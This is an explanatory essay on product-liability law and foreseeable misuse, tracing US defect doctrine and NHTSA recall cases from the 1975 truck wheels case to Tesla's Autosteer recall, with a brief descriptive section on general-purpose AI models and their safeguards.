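# Foreseeable Misuse and Product Defects: From Driver Assistance to General-Purpose AI

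## What a defect is and when misuse counts

Under product liability law, courts decide when the maker or seller of a product must pay for harm it causes. The United States also has safety regulation, which lets a government agency make a company fix a product even if nobody has sued. Both depend on finding a defect, which is a flaw in a product's manufacture, design or warnings that the law treats as the maker's responsibility. A product can be defective even if no part is broken. People use products in ways the instructions forbid. When a maker should have expected such use, it is called foreseeable misuse, and the maker may have to account for it in the product's design or warnings.

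A driver-assistance system can work as designed and still be recalled as defective because it doesn't do enough to prevent misuse. Suppose a driver switches on a feature that steers the car and keeps it at a set speed, then watches his phone, though the manual tells him to watch the road. The car holds its lane and speed, as its engineers intended, and kills someone. In December 2023 Tesla recalled its cars over this kind of misuse of Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed with the regulator, covered 2,031,220 vehicles and put the share with the defect at 100%. Tesla told owners in its notice, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, that in certain circumstances the feature's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a free software update.

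### Three kinds of defect

American courts take much of their vocabulary from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Third Restatement's volume on products (1998) sorts defects into three types, which are manufacturing, design and warning. Its text appears in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a law-school casebook chapter.

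A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. For example, a cola bottle may burst in someone's hand because of a flaw in its glass, while the other bottles from the same line hold. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.

A design defect is present in every unit of a product line. One example is a power mower whose blade keeps spinning after the user lets go of the handle. People reach under the housing to clear debris, which Adler and Popper (2019), in *The Misuse of Product Misuse*, call risky but "completely predictable". Federal rules now require blade controls on walk-behind mowers.

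A household example of a warning defect is a bottle of furniture polish that a mother left on a bureau for four or five minutes. Her fourteen-month-old child drank a little and died two days later. The polish was almost entirely a petroleum distillate, and a teaspoonful could kill a small child. The label carried a fire warning in red capitals and, further down in letters about a thirty-second of an inch high, a note that the contents "may be harmful if swallowed, especially by children". In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a $20,000 verdict against the makers. The judges held that a jury could reasonably find the note too hard to notice and too mild for so lethal a liquid.

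Misuse cases are rarely about manufacturing defects. In a truck case that CALI reprints, the Texas Supreme Court required a jury to find an actual deviation from the maker's specifications before it could call something a manufacturing defect. A steering system that worked as its engineers specified does not meet that test, so the argument has to be about its design or its warnings.

### Two tests for a design

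Judging a design is harder because there is no good unit to compare with the bad one. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* quotes California's version of the test from a 1978 case. That version applies to a product "used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable manner", so it covers some unintended uses.

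Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a feasible safer design would have cut more risk than it cost in money and usefulness. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, links this test to a formula for negligence that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of the harm multiplied by the size *L* of the loss:

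$$B < P \times L$$

In a hypothetical example, a blade brake adds $30 to the price of a mower. Without it, one mower in 5,000 will at some point cause a $200,000 injury that the brake would have prevented. The expected harm is $40 a mower, which is more than the brake costs, so leaving it out is unreasonable. But nearly all of that $40 comes from people who put a hand where the manual prohibits it. If their misuse does not count, *P* drops almost to zero and leaving out the brake is reasonable.

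Clune explains that some courts weigh a product's total risks against its total benefits, while others look only at the safety feature the maker left out. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury charge, the test is whether the product's dangers outweigh its usefulness, so that a reasonably careful maker would not have sold it in that form.

The test varies by state. By Clune's count, seven states keep the classic consumer-expectations test, while fifteen states and the District of Columbia require risk-utility analysis and proof of a reasonable alternative design. California and, more recently, Florida reserve the consumer test for products simple enough for jurors to judge without experts. Critics find the consumer test vague. Its defenders, including Clune, answer that manufacturers usually hold the information about alternative designs, and that jurors can handle expert testimony. When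 Ford argued in Nevada that consumers have no expectations about the strength-to-weight ratio of a car roof, the state's supreme court still let the jury hear expert evidence and decide.

### From intended use to foreseeable use

Early product-liability law covered much less misuse. Kenneth Ross, a lawyer for manufacturers, writes in the In Compliance Magazine article *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* that California's founding 1963 case referred only to products unsafe for their "intended use", and that the second Restatement excluded injuries from "mishandling" and "excessive use".

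The makers of the furniture polish relied on that idea, arguing that they sold it for use on furniture, not for drinking. The Fourth Circuit replied that "intended use" was only "a convenient adaptation of the basic test of 'reasonable foreseeability'". A company that sells products for the home must expect children to be there. The makers also knew of at least 32 earlier cases of chemical pneumonia from people swallowing the polish, ten of them fatal.

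Courts were slower to hold car makers responsible for foreseeable misuse. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), the Seventh Circuit ruled that the intended purpose of a car does not include collisions, even if the maker can foresee them. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), the same court dismissed the claim of a man whose car another driver had struck from behind at about 115 miles per hour. The majority held that General Motors did not have to "anticipate and guard against grossly careless misuse of his product by reckless drivers". Judge Kiley dissented. He could not see how a driver's use of the car's high speed was unintended when the company had designed the car for it and, according to the complaint, advertised it.

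The Eighth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). A head-on crash had driven the steering shaft of a Chevrolet Corvair back into the driver's head. The court held that a maker must take reasonable care to limit injuries in crashes because crashes are "statistically inevitable", even though cars are not made for crashing. The Seventh Circuit abandoned its own *Evans* decision in 1977.

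Driving drunk at over 100 miles per hour is misuse, though a crash in itself is not. In *Lebouef v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980), the Fifth Circuit held Ford liable for a crash that involved such driving. The car was a Mercury Cougar with a 425-horsepower engine, on tyres that Goodyear had designed and tested for about 85 miles per hour. The tread came off, the driver died and his passenger was seriously injured. Louisiana law referred to "normal use", which the judges read as covering every reasonably foreseeable use, legal or not. Ford had marketed a powerful car with an appeal to young drivers, so it should have expected some of them to speed, and it had to warn about the tyres or reduce the danger in some other way. Louisiana has since narrowed its rule to "reasonably anticipated use", a standard that the Fifth Circuit later contrasted with the old one, so the case is no longer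 a guide to the law there. The wider shift towards covering foreseeable misuse has lasted. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Foreseeable risk of injury; misuse* (2025), a jury instruction, extends a supplier's duty to use "for a purpose or in a manner which could reasonably be foreseen".

### Three questions that misuse raises

PropertyCasualty360 (2014), an insurance trade publication, points out that misuse is not a separate doctrine under the third Restatement. It can bear on several issues in the same case, and three of them are easy to confuse: whether the maker should have foreseen the misuse, whether the design was unreasonable given the misuse, and how much of the loss the misuser should bear.

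Foreseeability concerns what the maker could expect, however foolish the user was. The New Mexico Supreme Court's jury instruction committee tells jurors to consider the risk, not the user's culpability, and a plaintiff need not show that the maker foresaw the exact injury. But one court refused to follow "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination". Ross, in In Compliance Magazine, reports that teenagers pouring cologne on a candle to scent it was found foreseeable, while throwing a beer bottle at a utility pole was not. Courts have disagreed about young people who rock a vending machine until it falls on them. A misuse that nobody could have predicted at the time of sale also becomes harder to call unforeseeable with each report that reaches the maker.

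A design can be reasonable even if its maker can foresee misuse. Knife makers, for example, know that people cut themselves. The question is whether a better design was available at an acceptable cost, and whether a warning would be enough instead. Safety engineers follow an order of preference: remove the hazard if possible, guard against it if not, and rely on a warning last. Courts often follow the same order. But Ross's *Failure to Follow Warnings and Instructions*, also in In Compliance Magazine, describes a 2023 Indiana decision about a man who used a cutting torch on an empty drum whose label plainly told users not to. The court held that the seller could not reasonably have expected such misuse, and the claim failed. The cost of a remedy may also help explain why the two speeding cases came out differently. The victim in *Schemel* wanted General Motors to build slower cars, while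 Ford could have fitted better tyres or printed a clear warning.

The loss may be divided between the maker and the person who misused the product. Adler and Popper stress that unreasonable use is not necessarily unforeseeable, so a careless user may still have a claim. In one of their examples, a court found the user of a sauna 35% negligent and reduced the damages. In the polish case, the jury awarded money to the child's father and sisters but nothing to the mother. A few states still deny recovery to a plaintiff who is at all at fault, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025). Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026) write in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that under the American rule, a plaintiff recovers nothing if the misuse was unforeseeable and caused the injury.

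### Recalls, lawsuits and the two federal agencies

A damages suit determines who pays for an injury that has already happened. A recall is the maker's legal duty to notify owners of a safety defect and remedy it, which protects people who have not yet been harmed. No one has to divide fault in a recall, because no one is collecting damages.

Adler, then a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and Popper, a law professor, think this difference should decide the matter. They argue that unforeseeable misuse may defeat a lawsuit but has little or no bearing on a regulator's work, since it is far easier to redesign products than to change careless people. Manufacturers see a danger in this view. When the Commission sued Leachco over an infant lounger, the company's lawyers complained that the agency had found no objective flaw in the product, only parents who might ignore its warnings.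 In Compliance Magazine quotes them as saying that, by this reasoning, almost any product could be defective. The objection has some force, and it is a reason to keep asking whether a safer design was feasible even when no one is claiming damages.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects, and can order a recall if the maker will not start one. Most makers act before NHTSA issues an order, which is why Tesla could describe its Autosteer recall as voluntary. NHTSA's approach to how far misuse by owners counts in its decisions dates back to a 1975 court case about truck wheels.

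The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes to companies, states and other agencies, including NHTSA. It cannot order a recall or any other action. The two agencies can reach different conclusions about the same crash without either being wrong about the facts, because the NTSB can name a design as one cause among several, while NHTSA has to decide whether that design is legally a defect.

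### Level 2 systems and their limits

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise at all times. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are both Level 2, although BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. According to the recall report quoted by AARP, the American association for older people, drivers using Autosteer were responsible for keeping their hands on the wheel, staying attentive and intervening.

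Each system also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds and conditions its maker designed it for, for example divided motorways with clear lane markings and no cross traffic. A driver can misuse a Level 2 system by not paying attention or by switching it on outside this domain, and the car may allow both.

Whether a driver's misuse counts toward a defect depends on the car's usage controls, the features that keep use within its proper limits. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect whether the driver is holding it, and a camera can track the driver's eyes. Software can sound an alarm, lock out a driver who ignores repeated alerts, or prevent the system from engaging on the wrong kind of road. NHTSA faulted these controls in Tesla's cars. WhichCar, an Australian motoring site, quoted a spokesperson as saying that Autopilot's design could provide "inadequate driver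 engagement and usage controls".

### General-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, finding a bug in a program or comforting an upset teenager. Companies can build the same model into many products. The best-known examples are large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers train them on large amounts of text and other data, then train them further to follow instructions.

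The developer often sells the model through its own app, but many other firms pay for access over the internet, add their own instructions and data, and offer the result as a tutor, a customer-service agent or a companion. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy. One company may therefore train the model and another turn it into a product for a user neither has met. A product's intended purpose is the use its maker specifies in instructions, marketing and documents. That purpose is fairly clear for a tutoring app but very broad for the underlying model, which usually comes with a list of prohibited uses.

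Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use of a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. They run filters, often smaller AI models, that check what users type and what the model produces. They monitor accounts for patterns that a single conversation would not reveal, and they restrict the riskiest abilities to customers whose identity they have checked. All of these measures let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten the filters or close an account, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

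## The 1975 truck wheels case and the test for owner abuse

NHTSA's rule on misuse by owners comes from a dispute over overloaded pickup trucks. General Motors sold these three-quarter-ton Chevrolets and GMCs in model years 1960 to 1965, with an optional three-piece wheel supplied by Kelsey-Hayes. Buyers liked the wheel because they could change its tyre in the field and its small diameter let a camper body sit closer to the ground. GM fitted about 810,000 of these wheels to about 200,000 trucks at the factory.

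Some of the wheels broke on the road. In September 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to NHTSA's predecessor about a broken wheel that had caused an injury, and the agency began to investigate. General Motors answered that it had records of 53 failures, which its engineers blamed on the loads. Judge Harold Leventhal of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set out this history in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), which lawyers call *Wheels*.

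The owners had an excuse for overloading. With the Kelsey-Hayes wheels, a truck and its load could safely weigh between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds, depending on the tyres. But every truck carried a permanent plate that gave the maximum as 7,500 pounds, so an owner who trusted the plate could exceed the true limit by 12% to 36% without knowing it. The manual's weight chart omitted these wheels, and an owner who found the separate tyre table and multiplied one tyre's capacity by four could arrive at 7,200 pounds for a truck whose limit was 6,000. Dealers told many buyers that 7,500 pounds was correct. Chevrolet's 1965 brochure showed the truck with a camper over its cab and a motorboat in tow.

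In May 1969, General Motors began warning 280,000 owners of "a serious safety risk" under heavy loads such as campers, a phrase the trial judge quoted in the 1974 ruling *United States v. General Motors Corporation*. That October it offered free new wheels for the estimated 50,000 trucks with campers or other special bodies. Nader sued to make the agency look at the other trucks too. The agency counted 98 failures on those trucks, and in November 1970 it ordered General Motors to notify the remaining owners of a defect. The company refused, and the government took it to court.

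### The test

The government's lawyers argued that a part is defective if it fails in large numbers, whatever the cause. The trial judge agreed and ruled for them without a trial. General Motors argued that only failures within its load limits counted, because a part is not defective if it fails only "when the applicable instructions and warnings are ignored".

The appeals court rejected both positions. Congress had passed the 1966 safety act to protect ordinary drivers, including, in one senator's words, "an owner who is lackadaisical, who neglects regular maintenance". The company's lawyer had told officials that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". But the act protects the public only from *unreasonable* risk, and the judges read "unreasonable" as calling for a commonsense balance of safety and cost. Under that test, a wheel that collapses under four times its specified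 load is not defective, even if many owners overload it that much.

Under the court's test, a vehicle or part is defective when it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes use within the maker's limits, as well as abuse and neglect by owners that the maker could reasonably foresee, which the court called ordinary abuse. It excludes normal wear and unforeseeable abuse, which the court called gross abuse.

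The judges used "foreseeable" to mean within the expected range of real use, judged by experience with comparable vehicles and by what the maker had told owners about the vehicle's abilities. They thought it possible, perhaps even probable, that a handful of owners among more than 300,000 would load a truck to 12,000 pounds, but they would not call that foreseeable. A company that puts a camper in its brochure widens the range of use it has to allow for, because the brochure tells owners what the truck can do. The range can also differ between groups of owners. Police drivers treat cars more roughly than families do, so the same part might be defective in one group's cars and not in the other's.

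The maker has to prove that abuse was unforeseeable. The government only has to show a significant number of failures and, for parts that wear out, rule out age and wear as the cause. The court then presumes that the failures happened in specified use or under ordinary abuse. Without that presumption, the government would have to prove for every broken wheel that nobody had ever grossly overloaded the truck. The maker also cannot win by pointing to some cases of gross abuse if a significant number of other failures remain.

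The D.C. Circuit also held that General Motors' warning letters could not substitute for a defect notice. In the letters, the company attributed the wheel failures to certain conditions of use and admitted no defect, and its October offer may have led owners of plain trucks to think their wheels were safe.

### What makes a number significant

In a footnote, the court defined a significant number as more than trivial and listed three considerations: the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and the part's importance to safe operation. NHTSA (2016) restated the list in its *Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02* and added the severity of the harm. It cited *Wheels* for this addition, but the footnote does not mention severity.

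The government had sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures. Its statistician projected that, if investigators had contacted every owner known to have reported a failure, they could have collected 707 statements covering 1,503 failures. As a share of all the wheels sold,

$$\frac{436}{810{,}000} \approx 0.05\% \qquad \frac{1{,}503}{810{,}000} \approx 0.19\%$$

or about one wheel in 1,860 on the sworn figures and one in 540 on the projection. These are small fractions, but the court said that the number of failures normally won't be a substantial percentage of the parts made.

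The judges relied on the wheel's purpose rather than a comparison with other truck wheels, for which the opinion gives no failure rate. General Motors meant the wheels to last as long as the truck, so almost any failure was out of the ordinary, and some owners had lost wheels after 2,000 or 5,000 miles. The importance of the wheel and the severity of its failure are easy to settle, since a truck can't be driven safely on a wheel that may suddenly break. General Motors disputed neither the danger nor the claim that the number of failures was significant.

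The remaining question was what caused the failures, and the evidence was mixed. More than 100 of the 160 owners had fitted campers, while the company estimated that only 20,000 of the 200,000 trucks carried one. This imbalance supports the company's claim that weight broke the wheels, but it doesn't show that the weight was unforeseeable. A General Motors vice-president said that the design allowed for "a reasonable overload of 15 percent", and the agency calculated that 96% of the known failures happened at loads below that level. In interviews, owners of plain trucks reported 52 failures at loads below the wheel's rated capacity of 2,060 pounds.

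Even so, the government did not get its judgment. Some of its own witnesses described very heavy loads, including one truck that weighed 9,700 pounds loaded. Because the government's lawyers had insisted that the cause was irrelevant, they had not asked the owners who gave sworn statements how they had loaded their trucks. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back for trial, adding that the government might well win there because of the 7,500-pound plate. In November 1975, it also set aside the trial judge's $100,000 penalty in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1975).

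### How few injuries are enough

A defect requires a recall only if it relates to safety, which under the act means creating an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. Nobody disputed the link to safety in the wheels case. General Motors disputed it in two cases that the same court decided in 1977, after conceding in both that its parts were defective.

The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*, concerned a steering part in Cadillacs from 1959 and 1960. The pitman arm carries the movement of the steering wheel towards the front wheels, and when it snaps the driver can't steer. General Motors had sold 26,424 replacement arms for those two model years, against 4,519 for the two years before and 4,423 for the two years after. The company replied that the arms broke only during parking and slow turns, and its expert estimated the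 harm still to come:

$$\text{future harm} = \text{future failures} \times \text{chance of an accident per failure} \times \text{average severity}$$

He expected about 250 more failures. Two of the 64 confirmed failures in the company's files had led to accidents, and at that rate 250 more failures would cause about eight more accidents. After adjusting for severity with Texas police data, he predicted one incapacitating injury, one lesser injury and a less than 1% chance of a death.

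The majority dealt with this in a few lines. It found it sufficient that the arms had failed while people were driving and that a driver loses control when one fails, since neither fact was contradicted. Leventhal dissented in part. He thought his colleagues had turned a strong suspicion of danger into a conclusive presumption, and he would have let a maker try to prove that the failures were harmless. He did not think General Motors had proved it, because 64 confirmed cases were a tiny sample of the thousands of failures that the replacement sales implied.

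*Carburetors*, the D.C. Circuit's decision in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), concerned a badly fitted plug that could come loose and spill petrol into the engine compartment. Owners had reported at least 665 fires. The company predicted no more than three further injuries, because most of the plugs that were going to fail already had. The court answered that for so dangerous a defect even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was "unreasonably large". It had reason to distrust the company's forecasts, because in 1970 the agency had decided against a notice after General Motors predicted a sharp fall in failures, and that prediction had been badly wrong.

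These decisions are often useful to NHTSA, but less useful in misuse cases than they may seem. They set a low threshold for how much danger a *known* defect must pose. Neither case involved owner abuse, and the government did not have to prove a defect in either. A regulator who wants a recall over misuse must first meet the test in *Wheels*.

### When the driver may be the cause

The government lost a case in which it couldn't separate the car's part in an accident from the driver's. NHTSA alleged that the rear wheels of General Motors' 1980 X-cars locked too early under braking and made the cars spin. It sought a recall of all 1.1 million cars and a $4 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The agency had more than 4,000 complaints. After 113 days of trial, the judge ruled for General Motors, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the ruling in *United States v. General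 Motors Corporation* (1988), or *X-Cars*.

Wheels and pitman arms should not break during a vehicle's normal life, so broken ones are strong evidence of a defect. But any car will skid if the driver brakes too hard for the road conditions, and 82.5% of the reported skids happened on wet, snowy or icy surfaces. The government therefore had to show that X-cars skidded where a car without a defect would not have. The two sides tested 302 X-cars and 528 competing cars, and the X-cars were no more likely to lock their rear wheels first.

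NHTSA also argued that X-car owners complained more than other owners. But it had given the television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control on a slippery surface, with a driver instructed not to ease off the brakes or steer out of the skid. An estimated 53 million people saw it. There were more reports of skids in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast, the complaint rate for X-cars left unmodified by two earlier partial recalls had been about the same as for cars that NHTSA had investigated and cleared.

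The judges kept their ruling narrow, saying that complaints alone might prove a defect in another case and that NHTSA did not have to provide an engineering explanation. Still, the decision makes comparison with similar vehicles very important whenever the driver's behaviour is a plausible cause. The court pointed to Ford cars that slipped from park into reverse. NHTSA had received over 23,000 reports of this and found a much higher rate than in other makes, yet it settled without a recall. One difficulty was that the interaction between driver and car seemed critical to what went wrong.

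### The gearshift recall of 2016

NHTSA has repeatedly dealt with cars that roll away after the driver thinks they are in park. In an investigation that ended with a DaimlerChrysler recall in 2005, it found that the shift lever could come to rest between Park and Reverse. The car then stayed still just long enough for the driver to get out before it backed up under power. Besides identifying this mechanical quirk, investigators compared the frequency of the incidents with that in similar vehicles.

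The 2016 Fiat Chrysler case had no such quirk. The company had fitted a "monostable" electronic gear selector to Dodge Chargers, Chrysler 300s and Jeep Grand Cherokees. The lever looked ordinary but sprang back to the center after every shift, so drivers couldn't tell the gear from its position or feel. Some got out with the engine running and the car not in Park. NHTSA's *Vehicle rollaway, engine on* (2016), the report that closed the investigation, counted 686 complaints, 266 crashes and 68 injuries among 811,586 vehicles, or about one complaint per 1,180 vehicles and one crash per 3,050.

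The selectors worked as their engineers intended. The cars also sounded a chime and displayed a message if the driver opened the door when the car was not in Park, and the engine would not shut off until the driver selected Park. People missed these cues, partly because many could not hear the engine idling. NHTSA found that the design appeared to violate basic guidelines, such as making controls work the way people expect. Field data showed higher error rates with this design, and Fiat Chrysler had already switched to a lever that stays where the driver puts it.

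FCA US conceded the point before any court had to decide it. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 16V-240* (2016), filed in April, identified the defect as "the absence of an additional mechanism to mitigate the effects of driver error". This did not fit easily with the everyday meaning of "defect". Michigan Public's *What's so confusing about the gear shifters in some Fiat-Chrysler vehicles* (2016) said that the vehicles "weren't defective" and that the company had recalled them because the shifter confused people.

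Fiat Chrysler's remedy was software that automatically corrects the error. For example, the car shifts into Park if it is almost stationary, the driver has unbuckled and opened the door, and nobody is pressing the brake. The software was not ready in April, so in May the company sent letters telling owners to check the gear display and set the parking brake. In June the actor Anton Yelchin died when his recalled Grand Cherokee pinned him against a pillar and fence at his home, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Fiat Chrysler speeds up gear-shifter recall after Anton Yelchin’s death* (2016). NHTSA said the death might be related to the defect. Five days after he died, the company began sending Jeep owners notices about the finished software.

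A car that rolls away after a driver's error does not always have a defect. That December, NHTSA began investigating a different Fiat Chrysler selector, a rotary dial, after 25 reported crashes and nine injuries, according to Fortune (2016). On the website CarComplaints, a news headline beside the page *Dodge Engineering Analysis EA16002* gives the result for Dodge and Ram rotary shifters as "No Defects Found".

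### The test applied to software and automation

NHTSA issued its Bulletin in September 2016, five months after the gearshift recall. The agency said that software counts as motor vehicle equipment, including updates installed after the sale, and that the *Wheels* test applies to automated driving just as it does to carburettors. Some commenters on a draft worried about risks from "predictable abuse" of the new systems. NHTSA agreed that such risks may amount to safety defects, citing *Wheels*. It left hacking for later guidance.

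For software, NHTSA went further than the courts had. If engineers know the root cause of a hazard, it wrote, "a defect exists regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures". A coding error is present in every copy of a program, so it would be perverse to wait for crashes to confirm it. But the passage of *Wheels* that NHTSA cited supports the converse, that a record of failures can prove a defect when nobody knows the cause. The other decision it cited, *Carburetors*, followed hundreds of fires. The rule is also harder to apply to misuse than to a coding error, because an engineer can tell from the code that a driver *could* look away for a minute, but needs evidence about drivers to know how many do.

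NHTSA told makers to account for "any foreseeable misuse that may occur", particularly where a driver has to interact with the system while the vehicle is running. Its first example was an unconventional electronic gearshift that gives no tactile cue. The description fits Fiat Chrysler's recalled selector, though NHTSA did not name the company. NHTSA said such a design may pose an unreasonable risk if it neither warns the driver effectively nor guards against the mistake in some other way, such as immobilising the car when the driver's door opens. The requirement that a warning be effective matters because the recalled cars did have chimes and messages.

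The second example was a system that lets the driver give up control while the car is moving. Such a system may also pose an unreasonable risk if it doesn't adequately account for foreseeable situations in which "a distracted or inattentive driver-occupant must retake control", which is the main hazard of a Level 2 system. NHTSA cited no court decision for either example, and the *Wheels* test is not easy to apply to them. The test depends on the number of *failures*, and a broken wheel is clearly a failure. When a car steers as designed and the driver isn't watching, someone has to decide whether the car failed or only the driver did, which is the question on which the government lost *X-Cars*.

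The Bulletin is guidance and, by its own terms, "does not have the force or effect of law". NHTSA may revise it without notice. A maker that disagrees can refuse a recall order, as General Motors did over its wheels, and the government would then have to prove the defect to a judge from the beginning. When the Bulletin appeared, NHTSA was already investigating Tesla's Autopilot after a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016.

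## The 2016 Williston crash: two agencies, two answers

Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old from Ohio, was using Autopilot when he died in a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016 (Fortune, 2017). His Tesla Model S was heading east on US-27A, a divided highway with two lanes each way, when an oncoming truck turned left across his side of the road. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph, nine above the limit, and passed underneath. The impact tore off the car's roof, and the car travelled about 910 feet further. Florida police cited the truck driver for failing to give way.

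The weather was clear and the road was dry, yet neither Brown nor the car braked. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), his last action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. NHTSA estimated that he could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds. The NTSB calculated an upper limit from the crest of a low rise, 1,132 feet before the point of impact:

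$$\frac{1{,}132 \text{ ft}}{108.5 \text{ ft/s}} \approx 10.4 \text{ s}$$

The two agencies agreed on most of the facts. NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect, while the NTSB concluded eight months later that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash.

### NHTSA's closing report

NHTSA's investigation, PE16-007, covered 43,781 Teslas and ran from June 2016 to January 2017. The closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), first discusses automatic emergency braking, a separate system that should stop the car if the driver doesn't.

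The Tesla's emergency braking required both its camera and its radar to detect an obstacle. The camera's software recognised vehicles from a large set of rear-end images, and the radar detected vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The side of a trailer crossing the road fit neither pattern. None of the dozen carmakers NHTSA asked had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic up to model year 2016. On a test track, a Tesla and a Mercedes both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a crossing target. Comparison with similar cars had decided the X-car case, and here it favoured Tesla. The NTSB later agreed that the system was not designed to detect the truck.

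Autopilot itself was a harder question, because its design depended on a driver who was paying attention. NHTSA said the designers of a Level 2 system should consider four measures: telling drivers about its limits, monitoring their attention, making it obvious whether the system is on, and restricting its use on roads it is not meant for. Tesla had done something about the first three. On the fourth, its manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them switch it on wherever it detected lane markings.

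The car monitored attention by measuring small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands for long enough, it displayed a warning, sounded a chime 15 seconds later and a louder one 10 seconds after that, and then began to slow down. In September 2016, four months after the crash, Tesla shortened some of the waits before the first warning and added a "strike out" rule that disabled Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored the alerts.

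NHTSA then considered misuse, citing the *Wheels* rule that foreseeable abuse by owners can count towards a defect. It looked at a General Motors study of drivers using such systems, which found that most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less. Most of the Tesla crashes NHTSA reviewed had also developed in under three or four seconds, too quickly for a long distraction to be the obvious explanation. NHTSA called distractions of more than seven seconds, like Brown's, "uncommon, but foreseeable".

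NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, a formal demand for information, asking which kinds of misuse the company had considered and what it had done about them. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who wrongly believed that Autosteer was on, used it on unsuitable roads, stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated. They had tested countermeasures and built them into the released version. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's work appeared to have "addressed the unreasonable risk to safety that may be presented by such misuse".

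NHTSA settled the misuse question with that sentence but gave little evidence for it. The report described Tesla's design process and the features that came out of it, but a company can foresee a misuse, test a remedy and still choose one that doesn't work well enough. NHTSA did not publish any measurement of how often drivers looked away despite the warnings or used Autosteer on the wrong roads, although it noted that some of the crashes had happened in city traffic, in construction zones and at junctions. It also gave Tesla credit for the strike-out rule, which Brown's car did not have.

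NHTSA closed the case without ruling out a defect, saying that the closing "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists". It called driver misuse an emerging issue that it would keep watching. In a footnote, it said that drivers should read their manuals but often don't, so manufacturers have a responsibility to "design with the inattentive driver in mind".

### The 40% figure

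In the most widely quoted part of its report, NHTSA wrote that the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed had dropped by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. It explained in a footnote that the rates covered all miles driven before and after the installation, whether or not Autopilot was on. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the figure the same day, and Tesla cited it again in March 2018 after another fatal crash.

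NHTSA backed away from its calculation that May. In a statement reported by Insurance Journal (2018), the agency called it a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". The agency had wanted to check whether cars with Autosteer crashed *more*, which might have been a reason to investigate further.

Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland research firm, wanted to check the numbers and sued the Department of Transportation to get the data. The government released it in November 2018, 641 days after the firm first asked. The firm published its reanalysis as *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The table gives airbag crashes per million miles for all the cars, as NHTSA counted them, and for just the cars with complete mileage records.

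| Cars counted | Before Autosteer | After Autosteer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 43,781 | 1.33 (86 crashes) | 0.81 (192 crashes) | −39% |
| 5,714 with complete mileage | 0.76 (32 crashes) | 1.21 (64 crashes) | +59% |

The two rows show opposite results because NHTSA's calculation left out miles. Calculating crash rates before and after Autosteer requires each car's mileage when Tesla installed it. For 8,881 cars, the data included only an odometer reading from before installation and one from after. These cars covered roughly 58 million miles between the two readings, and NHTSA counted those miles in neither period. Another 14,260 cars had no earlier reading. NHTSA counted 15 crashes in these cars as happening before Autosteer, but counted no miles for that period. Leaving out miles inflates a crash rate, and most of the distortion was in the "before" rate.

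The 59% increase is not a reliable estimate either, and Quality Control Systems Corp. did not present it as one. It covers only 13% of the cars. In the firm's statistical model, driving further made a crash less likely, which may mean that even these records were inaccurate, or that crashed cars spent time off the road. Tesla had also switched on emergency braking and other safety features before it introduced Autosteer, so some of the pre-Autosteer miles were driven without them. NHTSA could have compared these cars with Teslas of the same age that never had Autopilot, but it had not asked for that data.

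So the data do not show whether Autosteer prevented or caused crashes. But they undermine NHTSA's explanation that it was only looking for a warning sign, because the cars with the most complete records showed one. The agency told Autocar, a British car magazine, that it was reviewing the analysis "with interest".

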